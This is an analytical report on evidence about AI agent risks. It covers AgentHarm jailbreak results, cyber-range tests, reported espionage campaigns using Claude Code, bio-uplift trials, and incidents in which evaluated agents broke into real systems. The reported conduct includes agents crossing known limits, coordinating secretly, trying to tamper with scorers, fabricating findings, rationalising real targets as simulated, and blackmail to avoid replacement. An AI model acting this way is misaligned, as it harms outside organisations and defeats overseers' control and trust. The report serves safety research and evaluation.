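Guo and colleagues tested VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, on 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they had generated to cover a wide range of attacks. It caught 21.6% of them. Its detection rate was about 66 percentage points higher on the skills that criminals had actually published. Language accounts for only part of that gap, because antivirus programs also tend to miss new code. Sentry's scanner, which adds a language model to fixed rules, caught the most malicious skills (98.4%), but it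 also flagged 937 of 4,000 popular skills that were presumably harmless. At that rate, a user who installed ten harmless skills would get two or three false warnings, and might soon approve the next skill without reading its warning.

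## Will agents carry out harmful tasks when users ask?

A user who wants an agent's help with fraud needs it to accept the task and complete it, so tests of misuse have to score both. Suppose one agent accepts 90% of fraudulent requests but completes only 10% of those it accepts, while another accepts 30% and completes nearly all of them. The first succeeds on 9% of requests and the second on almost 30%, even though the second refuses far more often. An agent that agrees and then fails does little harm, but its willingness will matter more once someone puts a stronger model in the same harness.

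### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark that measures both. The team wrote 110 base tasks by hand, ten for each of eleven kinds of harm: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, copyright, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence and terrorism. They expanded these to 440 tasks by varying the detail and adding hints. Each task requires several simulated tools that return prepared results.

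In one fraud task, the user asks the agent to find a passport forger and order a passport by email. A program checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. The agent earns partial credit for each check it passes, and its harm score is the average over all tasks, including those it refuses. A separate judge checks every message for refusals.

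The researchers made each request plainly, then repeated it inside a single jailbreak template that they had adapted from chat.

| Model | Refused, plain request | Harm score, plain request | Refused, with jailbreak | Harm score, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 13.6% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 15.7% | 3.5% | 56.1% |
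| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 68.7% |

With the jailbreak, Gemini refused less often than Claude but also did less harm. On the tasks each model accepted, Gemini earned about 58% of the available credit and Claude about 82%. The comparison is slightly rough because the researchers had to drop about 16% of Gemini's tasks after a technical fault.

Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, so the researchers also wrote a harmless version of every task, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate. Claude scored 82% on those too, so the jailbreak had removed most of its refusals without making it less competent.

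A simple instruction to refuse harmful requests cut the jailbroken GPT-4o's harm score from 72.7% to 9.5% and Claude's from 68.7% to 29.4%, but barely changed Mistral's. The researchers had not adapted the jailbreak template to that instruction.

These 2024 models are long out of date, and the tasks were easy even then. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that completing the tasks does not in itself demonstrate dangerous abilities. A high score shows that an agent is willing and has basic competence, but it could still fail outside the test, where a forger might not reply or a bank might block the payment.

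### Newer agents refuse plain requests

By 2026, plainly worded harmful requests mostly failed. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents on their DTap platform malicious goals in plain words, almost all of the agents refused, and the success rate was close to zero. The researchers then used 1,878 requests that their automated attacker had reworked, sometimes with planted material to support them.

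| Harness | Model | Malicious goals achieved | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 47.9% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 83.3% |

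The attacker had refined these requests, like the others on the platform, against a stand-in agent, so the rates measure how often jailbreaks that worked on that agent also work on others. A typical criminal has no such collection of jailbreaks and would probably succeed less often.

The harness made a large difference. GPT-5.2 achieved 58.8% of the malicious goals in OpenAI's kit and 38.6% in OpenClaw, while its success on ordinary tasks fell by only two percentage points. Results also varied widely between fields. Claude Code achieved 3.8% of the malicious goals in travel and 75.1% in medical services.

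Completion needs to be scored separately from compliance. Chen and colleagues report, for example, that GPT-OSS-120B went along with most attacks but often failed to finish them. Its success rate on ordinary tasks was even lower, so those tasks were probably harder for it. AgentHarm allows a cleaner comparison because it pairs each harmful task with a harmless version that requires similar work.

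Developers' own tests show further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful agentic requests, such as help with fraud or planning a violent attack, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI checks the agent's actions as well as its final reply, and runs the tests without the filters that protect the released product. The tests measure whether the agent behaves acceptably, but not how much of a harmful task it could complete if it agreed.

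### A simulated attack on a company network

Cyber misuse has the strongest evidence of any harm in this area, because researchers have tested models on whole attacks and developers have caught people using agents in real ones. Deciding what to refuse is particularly difficult here, because a security tester who has the network owner's permission may make exactly the same request as an intruder.

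The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network and requires 32 steps, from first exploration to complete control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

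A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a second range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as three successes against six would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower, where the earlier one had failed, makes a real improvement more likely. All these figures may understate what the models can do, because AISI limited how much text the models could process and found that they were still making progress near the limit.

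AISI had told Mythos Preview to attack and given it access to the network. The results therefore show what the model can do when directed, but not whether it would refuse to help a criminal.

The tests also don't show how well Mythos Preview would perform against a company that actively defends its systems. The ranges are small, have no active defenders and lack some common security tools. The model starts with network access and faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone has given it network access, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

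A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. If they had a 5% chance of detecting and stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps, only about 19% of otherwise successful attacks would get through. With a 1% chance, about 72% would. Nobody knows the real chance per step, which would depend on how quietly the model worked. The model had no reason to work quietly on the ranges, so its behaviour there is weak evidence of whether it could.

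A range can also make a model look less dangerous than it would be in practice. A criminal can try thousands of companies and pursue only the easy ones. A person can also help when the model gets stuck, and the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of Cooling Tower. AISI is now building ranges with monitoring and live responses to attacks, which should give better evidence of how models would perform against defended companies.

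### OpenAI's Critical designation

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. On 1 September, it decided that Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

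Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and built working attacks from them.

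This is impressive evidence of the central ability, but it doesn't show everything the definition requires. The published examples don't amount to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much the experts contributed. Breaking into a browser is also only part of an attack on a company, since the intruder must still reach something valuable without being stopped. OpenAI may have more evidence that it considers too dangerous to publish. As with biological weapons, it still makes sense to act before the proof is complete.

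The designation concerns capability, so OpenAI also had to show that criminals could not easily use it. On the company's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This difference may overstate the improvement. OpenAI says its fixed set of jailbreaks, which includes cyber ones, was written by attacking models to defeat earlier GPT models, so we would expect those models to score low. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise familiar attacks.

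Even at 91.5%, about one request in twelve gets past the model itself, and a user can rephrase and try again. OpenAI therefore adds filters, monitors accounts for misuse and makes the model stricter with users it considers high-risk. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Some of the safeguards also protect against attacks that no user has asked Astra to make.

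### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that spies had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in real break-ins. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

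Claude complied because the operators had deceived it. They said they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and each task looked legitimate on its own. A test of openly malicious requests, such as AgentHarm, would not have revealed this weakness.

Anthropic claims that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from exploration to a break-in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The company bases its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations per second.

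That speed is good evidence that nobody was typing each command, but ordinary attack software also works faster than a person. The percentage is also a poor measure of how much the operation depended on people. People had built the system that directed Claude, and they had to approve the attack's progress at certain points. Claude also created more work for them by exaggerating its findings and sometimes making them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

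Outsiders could check very little of the report, which names no victims and includes no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organisations search their own systems for the same intruder. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised this omission and said the techniques were all available off the shelf. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* also quotes Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who doubted that the attackers could get AI models to do what nobody else could.

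The critics' objections to the evidence are stronger than their objections to the campaign's novelty. Anthropic agrees that the group relied mainly on common tools, but claims that an agent operated them with little supervision. Only Anthropic has the records that could show how much supervision the agent had. AISI's later results make such an operation more plausible for 2026 models, but they cannot confirm what an older model did in September 2025. The campaign is best treated as a real case of misuse, reported by a single source, in which the agent's degree of autonomy is uncertain.

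### Later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attacks, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

One group, GTG-20006, spied on Ukrainian and European governments, diplomats and drone manufacturers. Anthropic links it to Russia and says its attribution is consistent with public reports about the group known as Midnight Blizzard. Investigators found that it had targeted more than 20 organisations. It took mail from at least eight organisations, and it took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. It also had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild the malware whenever a product recognised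 it.

This case is easier to check than GTG-1002. Anthropic names the malware and includes a section on indicators of compromise, and Microsoft had published a report in July on one of the methods the group used. This evidence supports the account of the break-ins, but outsiders still can't verify how much of the work Claude did.

Criminals have used agents in similar ways. In a report, Anthropic gives the label GTG-50014 to several operators it suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters. One of them broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operator then collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. According to CyberScoop, the report also covers Chinese undergraduates who ran an operation to produce exploits.

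Anthropic concludes that unsophisticated attackers can now carry out sophisticated attacks. An earlier study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse similarly concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out less for technical skill than for how well they coordinate AI systems. The cases are consistent with this view but do not show how much the agents helped. Groups like ShinyHunters stole data on a large scale before they had agents, and nobody can observe what the same people would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic also selected these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such attacks are.

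All the malicious cyber activity in the report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found none on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and cites Mythos's additional safeguards as an explanation. The attackers may also have had little need for a stronger model, since they were already breaking into organisations with the weaker ones.

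## Do agents overstep their authority without an attacker?

An agent oversteps its authority when it does something that nobody asked for and that its instructions or permissions don't cover, usually to complete its task. In 2026, agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations with no criminal directing them. All of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests at the time, so the cases are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

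### Three explanations

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to get a refund from a supplier. The assistant finds a password in an old message, logs in to the supplier's accounts and issues the refund itself. It may have wrongly assumed that the user was entitled to use the password. It may have known that the accounts were off limits but put the refund first. Or it may have had a goal of its own, such as keeping access to the accounts for later, and used the refund as an opportunity to log in.

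A tester can separate these explanations by changing one fact at a time. An assistant that misread the situation should stop once it learns that the password belongs to the supplier. One that puts the task first will carry on, but will leave the accounts alone if the refund has already arrived. One that has its own reasons for wanting access will try to log in even then. Clearer instructions can prevent many misreadings, but they won't stop an agent that disregards limits it already knows.

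After a real incident, investigators rely mostly on the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out between actions. This reasoning can be incomplete and can contain excuses.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called the flag. Some of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Over six days at OpenAI, they analysed the records of about 1,300 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents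 had exchanged.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents given these impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some of them found they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used this unauthorised message board.

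Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into their targets. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would check their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive or tamper with the scoring process. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments.

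This work led the agents to attack Hugging Face in search of information about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working credentials for the platform. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part and had begun to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Many stopped early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

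The records contain little evidence that the agents misunderstood their task. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and another gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 records and found that agents often acknowledged that the behaviour was unintended. They found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

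This evidence revises the accounts from the first weeks. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating, and also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira's remark is compatible with the later findings, since an agent can avoid causing damage while knowing that it has no right to be there.

A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, saying this would be social engineering, although the agents had already broken into the computer that would have sent the email. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

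So the second explanation, that the agents put success at the task above a known limit, fits best. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. But some agents took risks that could only hurt their own chances, volunteering for experiments that might crash their runs so that others could learn from the result. Many of these volunteers believed they had little to lose because their own attempts were already spoiled, though one gave up a very large remaining budget after others urged it to.

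Nobody had assigned the goal of helping the group. It may have come from training, since one OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to work together in certain cases. This is some evidence for the third explanation, but the group was still trying to beat the benchmark, and the records do not show any larger plan.

The investigation had important limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential details from the report. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, while the rest used a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis but were not confident they would have spotted any. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something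 worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation should ask both questions, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI accepts much of the blame for the Hugging Face breach. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. CyberScoop reported that the company considers the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. There had been warnings. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and on 26 June one gained administrator access to a system they shared. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, wiped the messages and approved new experiments on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that models were breaking out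 of their test environments and failed to act on them.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about 4 in 100,000, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, not counting others that installed a malicious package from one of the runs. In August, Anthropic found a seventh run, from January, that its first search had missed.

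One outside partner had built all the tests involved. The instructions told Claude to find a flag and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | Its response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database of real records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
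| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Considered the possibility, then decided that everything was simulated |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually realised that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

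In July, Anthropic blamed the test set-up more than the models, because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. By then, its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the records, changed the evidence they saw and checked whether they acted differently.

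Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, it more readily acknowledged that it might cause harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, given the same outputs without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

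These results suggest that Mythos 5's belief in the simulation was partly an excuse for continuing. Anthropic calls the two underlying problems "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". The limit still had some effect, since clear proof stopped the model, but Mythos 5 needed far more proof to stop than to continue.

Misreading explains more of Opus 4.7's behaviour. The model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because its systems were reachable and the name matched. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It was still reckless, because it almost never questioned whether the company was part of the exercise.

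The internal research model also misread the evidence, but it stopped on its own, so at first it seemed to be the best behaved of the group. When the researchers reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack most of the time, which showed that the single original run had made it look more careful than it was.

Anthropic found no sign in these records that the models had a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. So far the company has analysed its own models, but it has given METR access to investigate the incidents independently.

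The September assessment also reports a test of a new Anthropic monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the harm as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. The company's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably. A red team should therefore test a monitor on agents that give plausible excuses as well as on agents that state a bad intention.

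ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) lists Google and Meta among the other companies that have reported agents going rogue, but it does not describe their cases, so it cannot help us choose between the three explanations.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, Cyber Daily reported. AISI counted 19 such actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

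According to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes, the agents' attempts failed and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Ten of 122 runs is about 8%, but AISI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to estimate how often agents overstep. The split of 17 to two also does not show how much worse Mythos 5 is, unless both models had the same number of runs.

This case is harder to explain. The legal news service Out-Law notes that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online, so some may have misjudged what the challenge allowed. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes the institute as seeing "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". If an agent did deceive people outside the test, it is less likely to have simply misunderstood the test's scope, but the institute described the behaviours only as "potentially"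 deceptive.

### Were the tempting scenarios contrived?

Before these incidents, the best-known evidence of overstepping came from scenarios that researchers had written to provoke it. In 2025, Anthropic had models from several developers act as an email agent at a fictional company. In one scenario, the agent learned from the company's email that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive dropped the plan.

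Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. It placed the secret and the threat side by side in a small inbox and left the agent few other ways to achieve its goal, so a model might have treated blackmail as the expected next step in a story. Anthropic had itself acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and said it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

The incidents of 2026 rebut part of this objection, because they make it implausible that models overstep their authority only when a researcher has arranged every detail. Nobody designed the impossible ExploitGym tasks or the open internet connection to tempt the agents, but the agents still knowingly crossed limits and broke into real companies.

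But the incidents do not confirm the blackmail study's most alarming finding, that models acted to protect themselves from replacement. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents instead gave up their own runs to help the others. The settings were also unusual, because the developers had told the models to hack something, switched off many of the usual safeguards and let them work for many hours.

Researchers still need designed scenarios because waiting for accidents is slow and risks harm. In November 2026, Anthropic published Siren, a test that gives agents routine work and places something useful outside their permitted area. According to ETV Bharat, Mythos 5 misused it in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in 0.6% to 1.6%.

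### Why these rates don't describe ordinary use

The published figures for Mythos 5 alone differ widely, but they could all be correct because they measure different things. Mythos 5 accounted for one of the seven harmful runs that Anthropic found in its records, and it misused what it found in about a quarter of Siren's scenarios. When Anthropic simulated a misconfigured test whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

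The rate of overstepping in ordinary use is the share of tasks that give an agent both an opportunity and a reason to overstep, multiplied by the share of those tasks in which it does. Tests that use tempting scenarios measure only the second share. If a model oversteps in 1.6% of such tasks, and one task in 10,000 is of this kind, it will overstep in fewer than two tasks per million. If one task in 100 is of this kind, the figure is 160 per million. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often such tasks arise.

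The second number may also differ outside the test. The designers choose scenarios that invite misbehavior, and they often remove the finished product's safeguards. Infobae, an Argentine news outlet, reports that Anthropic says Siren's rates do not estimate how often models misbehave in real use, and that Sonnet 5.5 suspected a test in 67% of scenarios. A model that suspects a test can behave better than it would in real use, but it could also behave worse, on the assumption that nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

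Rates based on accidents have the opposite problem. The 4 in 100,000 figure includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it had any reason to attack something there. After finding the seventh run, Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. Dividing seven by 481 million would produce a tiny rate, but in most of those records the model had no comparable opportunity. The Hugging Face rate also depends on which agents are counted. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the message board joined the attack, but the participants were only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched.

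Tests with tempting scenarios are better suited to comparing models or safeguards under the same conditions. To estimate the risk in its own product, a company also needs to know how often its agents receive tasks they cannot finish within their permissions. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had impossible tasks, and two of Anthropic's incidents began when Claude could not reach its intended target. The company that runs the refund assistant could log each time a missing permission blocks the assistant, then check what it did next.

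## How far do AI models help with biological and chemical weapons?

AI models now outscore specialists on written biology tests, and people who use them give better answers and write better plans. The largest laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, did not show that the models help untrained people complete the practical work. No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with the stronger models of 2026, so developers have to judge those models mainly from written tests and expert opinion.

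Testers examine an argument with four steps: models can supply specialist facts, they can explain why an experiment failed, they can therefore help people without training, and this help makes an attack more likely.

| Step | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Models know specialist facts | Measured: many models outscore virologists on written tests | The best-known test leaves out openly hazardous material |
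| They can troubleshoot | Measured, on written problems | At the bench, a novice first has to notice the problem and describe it |
| They help untrained people | Measured: large gains on a computer, no clear gain in completing laboratory work | A laboratory trial with 2026 models |
| An attack becomes more likely | Argued, with a few reported attempts | A case in which a model's help clearly mattered |

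### Written tests of knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, covers laboratory methods and failed experiments. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 43.8%, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields.

The experts' score looks poor partly because of how the test is marked. Each question has a list of statements, and test-takers get the mark only if they identify every true one. On a list of six, someone who judged each statement correctly 78% of the time would score about 22%, and someone who did so 90% of the time would score about 53%.

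Several current models are around that higher level. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam scored 52%, tied for third among 13 models, compared with 21.1% for experts. This version of the test had no questions with images, so Beam's score isn't directly comparable with o3's. On a similar test about human pathogens, the 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, with Beam first, while experts scored 31%. Beam's weights are open, so people can run it without any filters or account checks that a developer might add to a hosted service.

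Developers could once cite such tests as evidence that a model was not dangerous, because models did worse than experts. They no longer can, as one of the laboratory trial's organisers explains in an article for METR (2026). A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, because whoever wrote the question has already picked out the relevant facts. A novice in a laboratory would have to identify them alone.

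### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices can use AI models to solve computer-based biology problems. The novices worked on eight sets of problems with either the internet alone or the internet and several mid-2025 models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for experts who had no AI help. Novices with models also outscored experts on two of the three other problem sets with expert scores.

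Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI models as 4.16 times more accurate overall than those without, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their adjusted accuracy rates, about 5% without models and 17% with them, make novices with models about 3.4 times as accurate. The sample was also small: ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did all the written and multiple-choice tests, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks.

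On most tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so novices weren't getting the models' full benefit. Models gave no advantage on one set of long virology problems, where novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Everyone in that test had received the key scientific paper, which Zhang and colleagues suggest removed the need to search for it. A model may therefore help most when a novice doesn't know where to look for information.

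Nearly 90% of the participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards do little to reduce dangerous use. But the Virology Capabilities Test deliberately excludes explicitly hazardous material, so many of its questions may not have triggered safeguards. The result is better evidence about safeguards on ambiguous scientific questions than on open requests for a weapon.

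### Trials of written plans

Anthropic has run controlled trials in which people plan how they would obtain a biological weapon but do none of the work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one with groups of eight to ten people, who had up to two days to write a full plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the steps a real attempt would require. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it compared.

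Anthropic found notable uplift in trials of this kind for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. With groups this small, one unusually able person can shift the result. If one of eight participants scored 100% instead of 20%, the group's average would rise by ten percentage points.

Later trials used experts. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial with 33 participants in which PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI help and 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, but the reviewers did not consider even the best plan fully viable.

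Scores of this kind are hard to convert into risk, because a plan can earn most of the marks and still fail on one essential step. Suppose a plan has ten essential steps, and the writer gets each one right 37% of the time without AI and 64% of the time with it. About one plan in 20,000 would be fully correct without AI, compared with about one in 100 with it. AI help would raise the average mark by a factor of 1.7 and the chance of a complete plan by a factor of more than 200, though that chance would remain small. Real errors are not independent, as this example assumes, so it does not estimate the actual risk. It does show that a modest gain in marks can come with a much larger relative gain in complete plans.

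Newer models have not always had such a trial. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 lists only automated evaluations in the headings for its biological results. These are cheaper to repeat for each release, but they measure what the model can do alone.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with practical laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

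The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used a model. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence standing in for making a virus: keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

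Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial rules out the very large effect that many people expected. Four of the 77 novices using models succeeded, so the true completion rate for such novices with these models was probably no higher than about 13%. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast was 27% with models and 12% without. The virologists were the least accurate,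 forecasting 40% with models and 30% without.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, and they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The smaller steps show more signs that models helped. The group with models did better on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without models, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with models also completed this task about six days sooner.

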